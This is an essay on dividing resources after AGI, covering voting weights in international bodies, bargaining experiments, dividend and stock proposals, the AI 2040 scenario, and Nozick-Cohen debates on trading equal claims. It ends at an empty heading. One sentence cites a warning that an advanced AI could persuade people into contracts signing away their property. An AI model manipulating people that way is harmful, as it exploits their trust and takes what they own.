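AI safety researchers have argued about whether equal weight for every living person, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, could be the focal point for AGI. Its defenders think any reasonable set of weights is so much better than a fight for control of the world that the exact weights hardly matter, as long as everybody can agree on them quickly. If vegetarians insist on adding animals, and others want future generations, their ancestors or God to have a say, each addition gives somebody a reason to reject the list, and the strong will take what they want while the rest argue. Outsiders who can inspect an AI's instructions could also easily tell whether it weights everyone equally, but would struggle to audit forty pages of special terms.

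Sceptics reply that they know of no real bargain that was settled by giving everyone in the world equal weight. They expect a few heads of state and company executives to negotiate a division case by case, and the public to hear about it afterwards. Even democracies rarely hold referendums on their most important decisions. Defenders answer that universal suffrage already comes close to equal weight inside many countries, so extending it to the world is a fairly small step. But if Drago and Laine are right about why rulers look after ordinary people, suffrage spread partly because states needed educated workers and willing soldiers, and AGI would remove that need.

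International organizations are a reasonable test of these claims, because sovereign states had to agree on the voting rules with no higher authority to impose them.

| Body | How votes are counted | Who or what has equal weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN General Assembly | One vote for each of 193 members | States |
| UN Security Council | Nine votes of fifteen, but any of five permanent members can veto most decisions | The five permanent members, with one another |
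| International Monetary Fund | Mostly in proportion to each member's financial quota; major changes need 85 percent | Mainly money |
| Council of the European Union | Most laws need 55 percent of member states with 65 percent of the population | States, and also people |
| European Parliament | Between 6 and 96 seats per country | Neither states nor people |

The sceptics do well on this test. Only the European Union's council gives people equal weight, and only in one half of its voting rule, since the other half counts states. In the European Parliament, which people elect directly, Germany has one seat for every 870,000 residents and Malta has one for about every 95,000. Members of the International Monetary Fund gave the United States about a sixth of the votes, enough to block any major change alone. The United States has more than 25 times as many votes per resident as India.

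Simple rules can help governments agree. They have repeatedly settled on one vote per state, although it treats Nauru and India as equals, because any other formula would have started an argument about each country's importance. Equality works as a focal point, but it means equality among the negotiating parties, who are usually governments. In a negotiation between Washington and Beijing, half each is a more obvious answer than 4 percent and 17 percent, their approximate shares of world population. Equal weight for each person would be an obvious rule only if people had some recognized standing in the talks, for example because voters in several countries had already demanded it.

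The history of the International Monetary Fund also casts doubt on the claim that complicated weights lead to a fight. The formula that guides its quotas combines national income, openness to trade, the variability of payments from abroad and foreign reserves. Members have quarrelled about quotas for decades without leaving. But they could quarrel safely because losing a vote at the Fund has never meant losing control of the future. If each month of haggling gave someone time to build an army of machines, a crude rule that everybody accepted in a week might be better than a fairer one that took ten years.

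### Bargaining in the laboratory

Experiments give some idea of when people insist on equal shares and when they concede a larger share to whoever has the stronger position. In Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's *An outside option experiment*, pairs of players took turns proposing how to divide £7, which shrank by a tenth after each refusal. One player in each pair could break off the talks and collect a fixed sum of £0, £2 or £4, depending on the session.

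If bargainers treated that sum as the fallback and split the rest, the player who held the option would get £3.50, £4.50 or £5.50. If instead the option mattered only when it was better than an ordinary deal, the player would get about £3.50, £3.50 or £4. The second prediction was much more accurate. An option of £2 barely changed the results, which still clustered around equal division, but an option of £4 ended equal division because its holder had no reason to accept £3.50.

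The owner's 40 units out of 120 resemble the £2 option, provided she would have to start the conflict herself and neither side has an income during the talks. If AGI would let her keep 115 units after a fight, her position is like having a £6.70 option, and these results suggest that a preference for equal shares would not stop her from taking more than an equal share.

Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer found players who gave up much more. Their 1982 experiments tested the Coase theorem, which predicts that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome. A coin toss made one student in each pair the controller, who could take $12 and leave her partner nothing. If both agreed, they could instead choose an outcome worth $14 and divide it however they liked. The Nash solution gives the controller $13, her $12 plus half of the extra $2. Most pairs who met face to face chose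 the $14 outcome, and many split it evenly, which left the controller with $5 less than she could have taken without her partner's agreement.

Hoffman and Spitzer suspected that the controllers didn't feel entitled to an advantage they got from a coin flip. In experiments published in 1985, they made the winner of a simple game the controller in some sessions, and in some they told players that the winner had earned the position. Unequal divisions were much more common when controllers had won the role and been told they had earned it. This suggests that equal shares will be harder to agree on after AGI, because the founders of a successful AI company will believe they earned their position. They may be more generous if they agree to share while they still think luck will decide which company wins.

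The sums in these experiments were small, and a student can afford to give up $5 to avoid an awkward conversation. Larger sums make people more willing to tolerate unfairness. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Steffen Andersen and colleagues had villagers in north-east India play a game in which one person proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. The largest prize was worth about 1,600 hours of work, a thousand times the smallest. People rejected unfair offers less often as the prize grew, and hardly rejected any when it was largest. A responder who turns down 10 percent of a small prize loses little, but turning down 10 percent of the largest would mean losing about 160 hours' wages, or roughly a month's pay, which few people could afford. Refusing an unfair offer would be even harder for a country with no other source of food or energy.

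An experimenter also paid out whatever the players had agreed, and no player could take the money by force. The experiments are good evidence that equal division comes easily to people, that a strong enough alternative overrides it, and that people who think they have earned an advantage share less of it. But a drafter can't infer from them how the leaders of a nuclear power would treat an offer of half the galaxy. Leaders answer to parties, generals and voters, any of whom might punish them for a concession that a student would make without much thought.

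### The case for waiting

People who want to delay these deals point out how little anyone knows about the resources being divided. If the United States took the Moon and China took the asteroids, either could turn out to be worth a thousand times as much as the other. Giving each party a fraction of every resource would prevent that mistake, but the parties could still be wrong about what they want. A government that cares only about security today might later care a great deal about how many happy people live in other galaxies.

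Regret by itself is a weak objection. If the American and Chinese governments share equally and it later becomes clear that China would have won, China will have given up about 5,000 units. It will have had protection against ending up with 1 unit in return, much as a homeowner gets something for her insurance premium even if the house never burns down. The more serious worry is that a party might come to see that its reasoning was bad when it signed, whatever happened afterwards. Officials could misunderstand the odds, or rely on advice from an AI that they couldn't check. (Individuals who sell their claims too early could make the same kind of mistake.)

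Forethought suggests letting an agreed future AI model cancel a deal if it judges that the deal was foolish given what people could have known at the time. Courts already release people from some contracts made under duress or by mistake, though poor judgment alone is seldom enough. Such a clause would be risky between great powers, because the side that pulled ahead would have a strong incentive to claim the deal had been foolish, and by then the other side would be unable to object. A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* raised the underlying problem that powerful parties have often broken agreements they made when they were weaker, so whether a deal works depends on how the parties would uphold it.

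The deal could instead expire. The signatories of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because they didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. A post-AGI agreement could likewise cover only the resources that people expect to use in the next 20 years. This would limit the damage from a bad deal, but it would also restart the race, as each side tried to improve its position before the deal expired. A power that then had a 95 percent chance of winning could expect about 9,400 of the next 10,000 units. Expiry would therefore remove much of the value of an early deal, which comes from still binding the parties once the uncertainty has gone.

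Lock-in is the most serious objection for anyone drafting an early deal. Two governments that might leave office within a few years would be deciding who owns the galaxies for everyone born later. But waiting keeps more options open only if nobody takes control in the meantime. If one power wins the race, its leaders will make the same decision for everyone, with less reason to consult anybody. For this reason, Forethought leans toward allowing early deals between great powers, which it considers both the most promising kind of early agreement and the hardest to achieve.

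The two powers could settle who owns what before deciding how to use it. They could agree on their shares now, set aside a large share for people in other countries and people not yet born, and leave distant galaxies alone for a century. By Ord's estimate, that delay would lose almost nothing.

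## Choosing the form in which people hold their shares

Suppose the powerful agree that everyone should have a share of post-AGI resources. A nurse in Kenya might receive a monthly payment, a stake in a public fund, stock in an AI company or the deed to a galaxy. These could all be worth the same at first, but some would be much easier to take away later.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, ranks the main proposals by how much control they would give citizens over capital. Philanthropy gives them none. Under a universal basic income, the government taxes companies and pays everyone cash, so citizens influence the capital only through their votes. A sovereign wealth fund owns company stock on the public's behalf and can pay out the dividends. Under universal basic capital, each citizen owns stock directly. The most extreme version gives each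 citizen particular machines and a switch that can shut them down.

### Who could stop the payments

Imagine a country of 10 million people with an AI company that earns $500 billion a year and pays it all out as dividends. A 20 percent tax on those profits would give everyone $10,000 a year. If the company moved its offices and data centres abroad, the country could tax only the business that remained. But if a public fund or individual citizens collectively owned 20 percent of the stock, they would still receive $100 billion a year, unless the new host country taxed the profits first or the company stopped paying dividends.

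The table applies the same tests to each form and adds titles to space resources, which Trammell and Ho don't rank.

| Form | Who could cut it off | Does it reach foreigners? | If an AI company moves abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philanthropy | The donors | If the donors choose | Donors can still give |
| Cash dividend | The government | Usually not | The government loses tax revenue |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The government | Usually not | The fund keeps its stock |
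| Individual stock | The company's home government or controlling shareholders | If they may own it | Holders keep their stock |
| Machines with switches | Whoever can seize the site | If they may own them | Owners keep their machines |
| Titles to space resources | The strongest parties to the treaty, or whoever gets there first | If the treaty includes them | Holders keep their titles |

Giving each person more control over their shares can weaken the control citizens have as a group. A fund with 20 percent of a company's votes can usually get the board's attention. Ten million people sharing those votes would have to organize first, and most small shareholders never vote. Universal basic capital could also consist of non-voting stock, which would give people an income but no say in how the company is run.

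People who prefer capital to cash fear that governments will stop paying once they no longer need their citizens' work. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, because nearly every developed country already makes large payments to elderly, disabled and destitute people whose labour has little market value. This is encouraging, but no government has yet had to support a whole population it didn't need. In those countries, most adults still work and pensioners vote in large numbers.

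Even if owning capital is safer than relying on a government payment, people given cash could buy stock themselves. Trammell and Ho give three reasons for handing out capital instead. First, people used to living on wages might save too little. Second, widespread ownership might protect everyone, including people who own nothing, from a few owners with enough machines to dominate politics. Third, a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers, particularly in private companies that accept only large investors.

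The switches are meant to replace the strike, since people whose labour is worthless could turn off machines instead. Restrepo's model suggests that citizens would gain no leverage by switching off their own compute. In his example, the owners of 95 units of compute receive 95 of the 100 units of output. If citizens owned 20 of those units and switched them off, they would lose 20 units of income, while the other owners would still receive 75. Citizens would gain leverage only from switches on something the other owners need, such as power lines or a chip factory. Those owners would then have good reason to build replacements, and a hacker who took control of the switches could black out a city.

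### Alaska's oil dividend

The Alaska Permanent Fund is the best-known sovereign fund that pays people cash. (Norway's much larger fund pays for public services instead.) Alaskans voted in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into the fund, and it made its first payment, of $1,000, in 1982. The state had planned to pay residents in proportion to the number of years they had lived in Alaska since 1959, but the US Supreme Court struck that plan down, so every eligible resident, including children, receives the same amount.

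The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. After inflation, the 2025 payment was worth about 30 percent as much as the fund's first dividend, although the fund had grown to more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident. The state can withdraw 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, which came to about $3.8 billion for the 2026 budget year. Less than a fifth of that went to dividends, and most of the rest went to public services in a state with no income tax.

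Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal, but not the dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022 to help close a budget deficit. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend has to compete with other spending in each annual budget. So the principal has survived for about fifty years, while politicians have repeatedly reduced the dividend. A drafter who wants a dependable income should protect the payment as firmly as the principal, for instance by fixing the fraction of the fund's value that goes to individuals.

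Only Alaska residents qualify for the dividend. A Kenyan with permanent residence who lives in Anchorage can collect it, but someone born in Anchorage who moves to Seattle for good cannot. People in other states and countries get nothing, even though Alaskans didn't make the oil either.

Alaska also had an advantage that a government taxing AI would lack, because its oil field stays put even if an oil company leaves. The fund has since invested its money around the world, so most of its income no longer depends on companies staying in Alaska. A country that hosts AI companies could imitate Alaska by taking shares in them early, or by charging rent for things that can't move, such as land and sunlight.

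### Buying into the company that builds AGI

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people all over the world buy their stock. He thinks this roughly resembles the present situation. In his main example, a single American company is listed on the stock market, and foreign governments and citizens may buy shares, up to perhaps 20 percent for any one country. China could therefore own part of the project instead of racing against it.

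The US government would still regulate the company and could stop it from releasing a dangerous product. But the government would promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalize the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. The company would also spread its data centres over several countries. If the United States broke its promise, the other host countries could, as a last resort, seize the data centres on their territory.

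Bostrom wants to rely on property law because it is older and better tested than any institution governments might invent for AGI. He also expects powerful people who own the stock to defend everyone's property rights along with their own. This is an advantage over a cash dividend, whose recipients may have no powerful allies, but the stock gets this protection because the rich own so much of it.

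*If stars were given out today* uses wealth figures from the bank UBS to calculate how many stars each person would get if stars were divided in proportion to wealth. The table applies the same figures to an AGI company worth $10 trillion, assuming that everyone invests the same fraction of their wealth and that together they buy the whole company. An equal split among 8.2 billion people would give each person about $1,220 of stock.

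| Personal wealth | Share of people | Share of wealth | Average stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under $10,000 | 39.5% | 0.5% | $15 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 42.7% | 12.6% | $360 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 16.3% | 39.4% | $2,950 |
| Over $1 million | 1.5% | 47.5% | $38,600 |

A person in the top group would own about 2,500 times as much as a person in the bottom group. The real gap would probably be wider, because poor people keep little of their wealth in stocks and many have no access to a broker.

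Bostrom acknowledges the inequality but compares it with what nationalization would produce. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates that the coefficient is about 0.89 for the world's wealth and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership. If the United States nationalized AGI and gave every American an equal stake, the coefficient for the world would be about 0.96, because nearly 96 percent of people aren't American and would get no stake. Governments and charities could also buy stock for people too poor to invest, and taxes on the company's profits would benefit some people who own no stock.

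Open investment compares well with American nationalization, but a drafter who wants equal shares should also compare it with giving the stock away. Someone who pays $100 for stock worth $100 gains a chance to invest, and any later profit is a return on money she already had. If the company gave away 10 percent of its stock in equal shares, each person would get about $122 worth, which is a small sum but eight times what people in the poorest group would own under open investment.

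Control could be even more concentrated than ownership. Bostrom suggests, purely as an illustration, three classes of stock with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the first class, but only citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI could hold the other two. If founders held 1 percent of the company in the 1,000-vote class and everyone else held ordinary stock, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely held, but the model doesn't guarantee either.

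### Cash on Earth and claims in space

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, combines a cash dividend with claims to space. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project offers the scenario as a recommendation. Rodriguez and Cox report, in a summary of an interview about it, that its authors give something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

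By 2036 or 2037 in the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. Countries limit their growth by trading compute permits, and the proceeds fund a citizen's dividend. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that the dividend is tied to the amount of compute because the prices of most other goods collapse. After adjusting for falling prices, the dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Tying it to compute avoids a floor that stays fixed while the economy grows sixtyfold.

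People outside the two leading powers are less secure. Their governments get data centres, access to the AIs and a share of future AI wealth in return for following the rules. Alexander calls this "a nice gesture", because the agreement could work without them. A Kenyan's income would therefore depend on two foreign governments staying generous, which would place it somewhere between a cash dividend and philanthropy in the table above.

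AI Futures Project put the division of space in an epilogue and a supplement. According to Alexander, the team worried that policymakers in Washington would be put off by reading about auctions of galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critical response, reports most of the terms:

- People receive claims to space resources and can trade them for assets on Earth.
- Holders might have to wait before selling, a restriction that the supplement itself describes as somewhat paternalistic.
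- The authors float releasing 10 percent of the resources at once, 10 percent after a century, 10 percent after a millennium and so on.
- One plan reserves 10 percent for people who have behaved altruistically.
- Universal rights apply everywhere, whoever owns the territory.

The claims go to everyone, and a reader in an Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040* put each person's at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or two galaxies by Ord's count. An auction then settles who gets how many, and its effect depends mainly on what people bid with. If everyone had the same number of tokens and couldn't buy more, it would work like Dworkin's auction. If people bid dollars, the result would follow wealth, and in the Milky Way the average millionaire would get 400 stars while about six people with under $10,000 would share one. According to the critical response, the result would probably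 be closer to the dollar auction, because rich people could buy other people's claims.

The staged release would leave something for people not yet born and let people correct the mistakes of each round in the next. But the intervals can't keep growing tenfold, because the tenth release would then come after ten billion years, and at the rate of loss Ord estimates, most of the galaxies would be out of reach by then. Intervals of a century or a millennium would put almost none of them out of reach. The critical response suggests releasing space by distance instead, starting with everything within 1,000 light-years and releasing each further shell of 1,000 light-years later, through some future competition or civic process. At that pace the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, would be released in about the 2,500th round.

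The tenth reserved for altruists comes to about 2 billion galaxies. If a million people qualified, each would get 2,000 of them, roughly 900 times an ordinary share. Rewards that large would tempt people to run dangerous projects in the hope of a prize, which is also the problem with division by contribution. According to the critical response, people would also game the criteria, and anyone afraid of permanent poverty would try to get rich before AGI instead of relying on a prize for good behaviour.

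The universal rights include bans on torture and slavery. These bans matter more for titles to territory than for cash, because the owner of a remote galaxy could mistreat whoever lives there without anyone finding out for millions of years. The supplement concedes that a superintelligence might need "non-trivial reflection" to work out exactly what the bans cover. One difficulty is deciding which experiences are bad for the mind that has them. One of the scenario's authors replied in the forum discussion that people should mostly leave such questions to AIs by then, and that the epilogue only sketches what the answers might look like.

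The Outer Space Treaty bars governments from issuing these titles, and lawyers disagree about whether it even allows mining, as the Canadian Bar Association's *Equity in the Space Frontier* explains. A new treaty would have to create the titles, and something would have to enforce them. The supplement suggests sending a superintelligent guard with every probe, according to Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026). *On Owning Galaxies* warns that an advanced AI could persuade people to sign away their property in a legally binding contract. A monthly payment is safer in this respect if the recipient can't sign away future payments.

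### Votes weighted by clout

The wider agreement in *AI 2040* has a weakness that could affect every form of share. Countries ban whatever is considered unsafe by "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)". *AI 2040* generalizes this rule from an episode in which a Chinese company finds a promising way to make AIs that keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't. The American president phones Xi Jinping, they threaten each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

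*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, objects that this merely helps governments use force with better information. Agreements normally narrow what the parties can fight about, as the World Trade Organization's dispute-settlement procedure is supposed to do. The critique also doubts that the two powers could agree on such a procedure. With only two votes, every disagreement is a tie, and neither power would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

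One of the authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. He argued that open research and letting each side disable the other's compute would be an improvement even if governments had to handle disputes as they arose. That is a reasonable defence of a plan to prevent a catastrophe, since two governments can agree to stop something dangerous without agreeing on what is fair.

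This defence is much weaker if the same governments also decide who owns what. The weighting by clout applies to rules for training AI, and nothing in the scenario extends it to galaxies. But the countries with the most clout would negotiate the treaty on space and could later amend it. According to the critical response to the epilogue, the supplement itself warns that if people expect a division by bargaining power, they will spend the crucial years competing for position instead of reducing the risks.

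A drafter could separate the two kinds of decision. The United States and China might keep the power to ban a dangerous training method overnight, while any change to people's shares would need the consent of countries with, say, two-thirds of the world's population. The two countries together have about a fifth of the world's people, so they couldn't lawfully cancel a Kenyan's claim by themselves.

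## Testing whether voluntary exchange would undo equal shares

A Kenyan who held a claim to a galaxy could sell it. If enough people sold theirs, a few buyers could end up with nearly everything without any government cancelling a claim or anyone breaking a rule. Whether this would happen is a question about economics and history. It is separate from whether the outcome would be unjust if every sale was fair, so someone could expect equality to vanish within a century and see nothing wrong with that.

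### A million quarters

Robert Nozick made the best-known argument that equality can't last if people are free to exchange what they have. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he lets readers start from whatever distribution they think just, such as equal shares, and calls it D1. Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star, then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his home games. A million people come during the season, and each drops a quarter into a box with his name on it. Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else. The fans were entitled to their money under D1 and chose to give him some of it, so Nozick asks how the new distribution, D2, could be unjust.

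The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes two problems for anyone who wants to restore equality. They have to explain where the injustice came from, since the starting distribution, D1, was just and so was every payment. They also seem to be taking back the right they gave the fans to spend their shares as they liked. Nozick concludes that nobody can maintain a fixed pattern of holdings without "continuous interference with people's lives". A strict rule of equality would even stop you from spending your share on a present for your sister, though you could spend it on yourself.

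The arithmetic is the same for galaxies. If each of 8.2 billion people gave a popular entertainer 1 percent of their claim, she would own about 200 million galaxies.

Nozick's argument is much weaker against an equal start than against permanent equality. Mack (2022) reports, in *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Hillel Steiner's point that the argument doesn't challenge a single initial assignment of natural resources. Nozick complains that theorists of distribution treat goods as if they "appeared from nowhere", when somebody made them and already has a title to them. But he allows that the usual theories might be useful for things that really did appear from nowhere. Nobody made the Andromeda galaxy, so a follower of Nozick could accept equal initial claims to it and object only to rules that stop people from trading those claims afterwards.

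### What the fans and their neighbours want

The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied in *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, a chapter of his book *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995). In passages quoted in the blog post *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* (2005), he argues that a fan who would pay 25 cents to watch Chamberlain might still not want him to end up with all the quarters. She might care more about living in a society without rich and poor. But her quarter is one of a million, so if she stayed home she would miss the game and change nothing. Cohen suggests that people like her could vote for a tax that limits differences in wealth, and then buy tickets without worrying.

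Nozick had considered whether people might keep shares equal by choice. He thought this would require everyone to want equality above all, to know which of their actions would upset it, and to coordinate with strangers. Good AI advisers could help with the information and the coordination, but they couldn't make everyone want equality above all. Cohen's tax would still fall on a fan who cares only about basketball.

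Cohen answers that fan by pointing to the contract's effects on other people. Nozick says that the shares of people outside the contract haven't changed. Cohen replies that what you can do with your share depends on what other people have. If you and your neighbours have $100,000 each, you can compete for a house by the sea, but once a few of them have $10 million, they can outbid you. Cohen adds that the contract may also be against the interests of people not yet born. He also worries that large holdings give their owners "an unacceptable amount of power over others". Nozick concedes part of this, since he wouldn't let anyone buy all the drinkable water in the world, or let the owner of the last water-hole in a desert charge whatever he liked.

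*What Does Wilt Chamberlain Owe to Society?*, a recent defence of Nozick, responds to the objections that Chamberlain owes society for the infrastructure he uses and that markets reward morally arbitrary advantages. Cohen's objection about power is different, because it holds even if Chamberlain owes nobody anything and fully deserves his talent.

The strength of Cohen's argument depends on the resource. Someone who bought most of the Sun's output could leave everyone else's machines without energy, but someone who bought ten thousand distant galaxies could do very little to a person on Earth. A drafter who worries about power therefore has much more reason to restrict trade in nearby resources than in distant ones.

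### Selling early

Forethought describes a trade that could concentrate claims before anyone has used them. In its example, Annie and Bob don't know whether anyone will ever auction the stars to private buyers. Annie minds risk less than Bob, so he agrees to give her part of what he would gain from an auction, and she guarantees him a minimum if there isn't one.

Suppose Bob has $100,000 and a claim that has a 10 percent chance of being worth $1 million and is otherwise worthless. If each doubling of his wealth matters equally to him, he will sell the claim for anything above about $27,000, although it is worth $100,000 on average. Annie values every dollar equally, so she will pay up to $100,000. If he sells it to her for $50,000, both are better off by their own standards. If most people are like Bob, people like Annie will end up with most of the claims.

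That is hard to object to if Bob understands what he is selling. In an example of Cohen's, a rolling pin rolls downhill from one kitchen into another, and the neighbour mistakes it for one he lost. Nobody has done anything wrong, but the neighbour still seems to have no title to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies on Nozick's behalf that a just transfer needs more than the absence of wrongdoing, and that most people would expect it to be informed and voluntary. By that standard, a farmer who sells her galaxy to a company with a far better AI adviser may have a complaint, even if the company told no lies.

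### Saving, returns and luck

People who never sell can still drift apart. If two holdings start equal and one grows continuously by one percentage point a year more than the other, the ratio between them after t years is

e^(0.01t)

which is 2.7 after 100 years and 148 after 500.

The forecast of permanent inequality that Alexander discusses in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* plausibly assumes that AI advisers would equalize returns, but it leaves out spending. If two people earn the same return and one spends 1 percent of her holding every year while the other spends nothing, the ratio of their holdings after 500 years is again 148.

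Luck would have a similar effect even if everyone had the same habits. Suppose chance raises or lowers the growth rate of each person's wealth by about 10 percentage points in a typical year, independently of everyone else's. The luckiest 1 percent would own about 9 percent of everything after 100 years and 46 percent after 500. A shared fund would remove most of this inequality, because good and bad results would cancel out.

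All these figures assume that growth can continue for centuries. But the number of galaxies is fixed, so an owner who already uses all of hers can get more only by acquiring someone else's. Rules on selling galaxies would then matter more than rates of return.

### The yard-sale model

Equality can disappear even if nobody is more skilled, thrifty or ruthless than anybody else. The physicist Anirban Chakraborti described a model of this in 2002. In each round, two people toss a fair coin for a fixed fraction of the poorer person's wealth. The science writer Brian Hayes named the model after yard sales, where people sometimes pay a little too much and sometimes too little.

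Suppose two people start with 100 units each and stake 20 percent of the poorer person's holding on each toss. After one toss they have 120 and 80. The next stake is 16 units, which leaves them with either 136 and 64 or 104 and 96. On average, neither gains from a toss. But a win multiplies the poorer person's holding by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8, so one of each leaves her with 96 percent of what she had. If she stays poorer through ten wins and ten losses, she ends up with 66 percent. Her losses are harder to win back because the stakes shrink as she gets poorer.

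In a large population, this continues until a tiny group owns almost everything. The mathematician Bruce Boghosian and two colleagues proved in 2015 that the Gini coefficient in the model keeps rising toward 1.

Redistribution stops this. Suppose a tax takes 1 percent of each holding after every round and returns the proceeds in equal shares. If the average holding is 100 units, a person with 1 unit pays 0.01 and receives 1, which nearly doubles her wealth, while the most she could have lost on a toss was 0.2. Even a small tax keeps people from losing everything, as long as the coin is fair. If richer players win more often than poorer ones, the tax has to be large enough to offset their advantage.

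The model is too bleak a picture of trade because a coin toss creates nothing, whereas Chamberlain's fans got a season of basketball for their quarters. People can also decline a bet, and a cautious person would rarely risk a fifth of what she owns. The model is therefore a poor guide to how quickly equality would erode. But it does remove a common reason for complacency, the belief that fair dealing between equals keeps them roughly equal.

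### What happened when people could sell

From 1992, Russia gave nearly all of its 148 million citizens vouchers that they could sell or exchange for shares in state companies. Prices rose more than twentyfold that year, and many people sold their vouchers for very little. At the prices investors paid in the voucher auctions, all of Russian industry was worth about $12 billion, or roughly $80 per citizen. About a third of the vouchers went into investment funds, many of which collapsed or turned out to be frauds. By the end of the decade, a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's oil and metals.

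The right to sell was only partly to blame. Most Russian companies chose a form of privatization that let managers and workers take 51 percent of the shares before outsiders could bid. Several of the largest fortunes came from a different scheme in 1995 and 1996, in which the government pledged stakes in oil and metals companies to banks in return for loans. A ban on sales also does little good if people can sign away control. Czechoslovakia didn't allow people to sell their vouchers, but in the first round they handed about 70 percent of their bidding points to investment funds, and some fund managers looted the companies.

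The Dawes Act of 1887, a harsher case, broke up land that Native American tribes held in common and assigned parcels to individuals, with 160 acres for the head of a family. The US government was supposed to hold each parcel in trust for 25 years, during which the owner couldn't sell it. By 1934, Native American land had shrunk from about 138 million acres to 48 million. Most of the loss didn't come from private sales, since around 60 million of the lost acres were "surplus" land that the government opened to settlers and others. But individual owners also lost about 27 million acres, roughly two-thirds of what they had received.

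Many Native Americans who lost their allotted land never freely chose to sell it. In 1906 Congress let officials end the trust period early for owners they judged competent, and officials sometimes did so without the owner's consent. The land then became taxable, and people lost it through unpaid taxes, debt and fraud. Anyone drafting a waiting period should therefore be careful about who can shorten it.

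Land that stayed in trust instead gained more and more owners, because all of an owner's heirs inherited the parcel together, and then their heirs did. In 1987 the US Supreme Court described a 40-acre tract with 439 owners, a third of whom received less than five cents a year in rent. The tract earned $1,080 a year and cost the government an estimated $17,560 a year to administer.

The best evidence that a ban on sales can work comes from Alaska. In 1971 Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims by transferring 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion, mostly to new corporations. About 80,000 people received shares, typically 100 each in a regional corporation, and couldn't sell them for 20 years. Before the ban expired, Congress extended it for each corporation until its shareholders vote to lift it. The regional corporations have kept the ban, and after more than fifty years they still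 belong overwhelmingly to Alaska Natives and their descendants.

The ban had drawbacks. Nobody could buy up the shares of a badly run corporation and replace its managers, and the economist Steve Colt calculated that the regional corporations lost about 80 percent of their original cash on business operations between 1973 and 1993. People born after the law passed received no shares unless they inherited them or a corporation voted to issue more. The law did more to even out luck between regions, because each regional corporation has to share 70 percent of its net revenue from timber and minerals with the others. A region without a mine therefore gets some of the income from a region that has one.

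None of these cases closely resembles an auction of galaxies. Russians and Native Americans were often poor, badly informed and under pressure from people with more power. The citizen's dividend in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would remove the poverty but not the difference in knowledge between buyers and sellers.

### Who could afford the galaxies

One critic of *AI 2040* argues that letting people trade their claims to space for assets on Earth would create a permanent underclass. Its members would be rich by the standards of 2026, but energy ultimately limits how long a mind can run, so a person with 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as a person with one. A commenter in another discussion doubted that most people could sell their claims, because there may not be enough money to buy those of more than a small minority.

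We can test both views with an estimate by Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, that an average galaxy costs between $250 and $25,000 invested in the stock market today. The upper figure comes from assuming that 20 billion galaxies are together worth as much as all the world's assets, which he puts at about $500 trillion. If they are instead worth as much as the $260 trillion of assets that people can readily invest, each costs $13,000. The table compares these prices with the $16 trillion that billionaires own.

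| Price of a galaxy | Price of all 20 billion | What $16 trillion would buy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $25,000 | $500 trillion | 3% |
| $13,000 | $260 trillion | 6% |
| $1,600 | $32 trillion | 50% |
| $250 | $5 trillion | All of them, with $11 trillion left over |

The commenter is right if the price of a galaxy is near the top of Kwa's range, and the critic is right if it is near the bottom. Billionaires could buy half of all galaxies at $1,600 each, a price well inside the range. Even at $25,000 each, everyone with more than $1 million could together buy nearly half, but only by giving up everything they own on Earth.

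The commenter's argument is also partly circular. If most people want to keep their galaxies, the price will be high and few people will need protection from selling. If most people don't care about galaxies, they will all try to sell, the price will drop, and a few enthusiasts will be able to buy nearly everything. Kwa thinks the price can't fall much below $250, because whoever is in power centuries later would call such a cheap auction unfair and reverse it, or shoot down the owners' probes. If he is right, buyers also have a reason to want limits on sale, since they couldn't rely on keeping galaxies bought at prices that look unfair.

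Kwa says he holds his estimate weakly, and it assumes that today's wealth will still buy things after AGI. *On Owning Galaxies* questions whether property rights would survive. On the available evidence, the critic has identified a real risk but not a certainty, and the risk is greatest if people have to decide early, while they are still poor. At $13,000 a galaxy, an average claim would sell for about $32,000, at least three times as much as anyone in the poorest 40 percent of the world owns now.

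### Limits on sale

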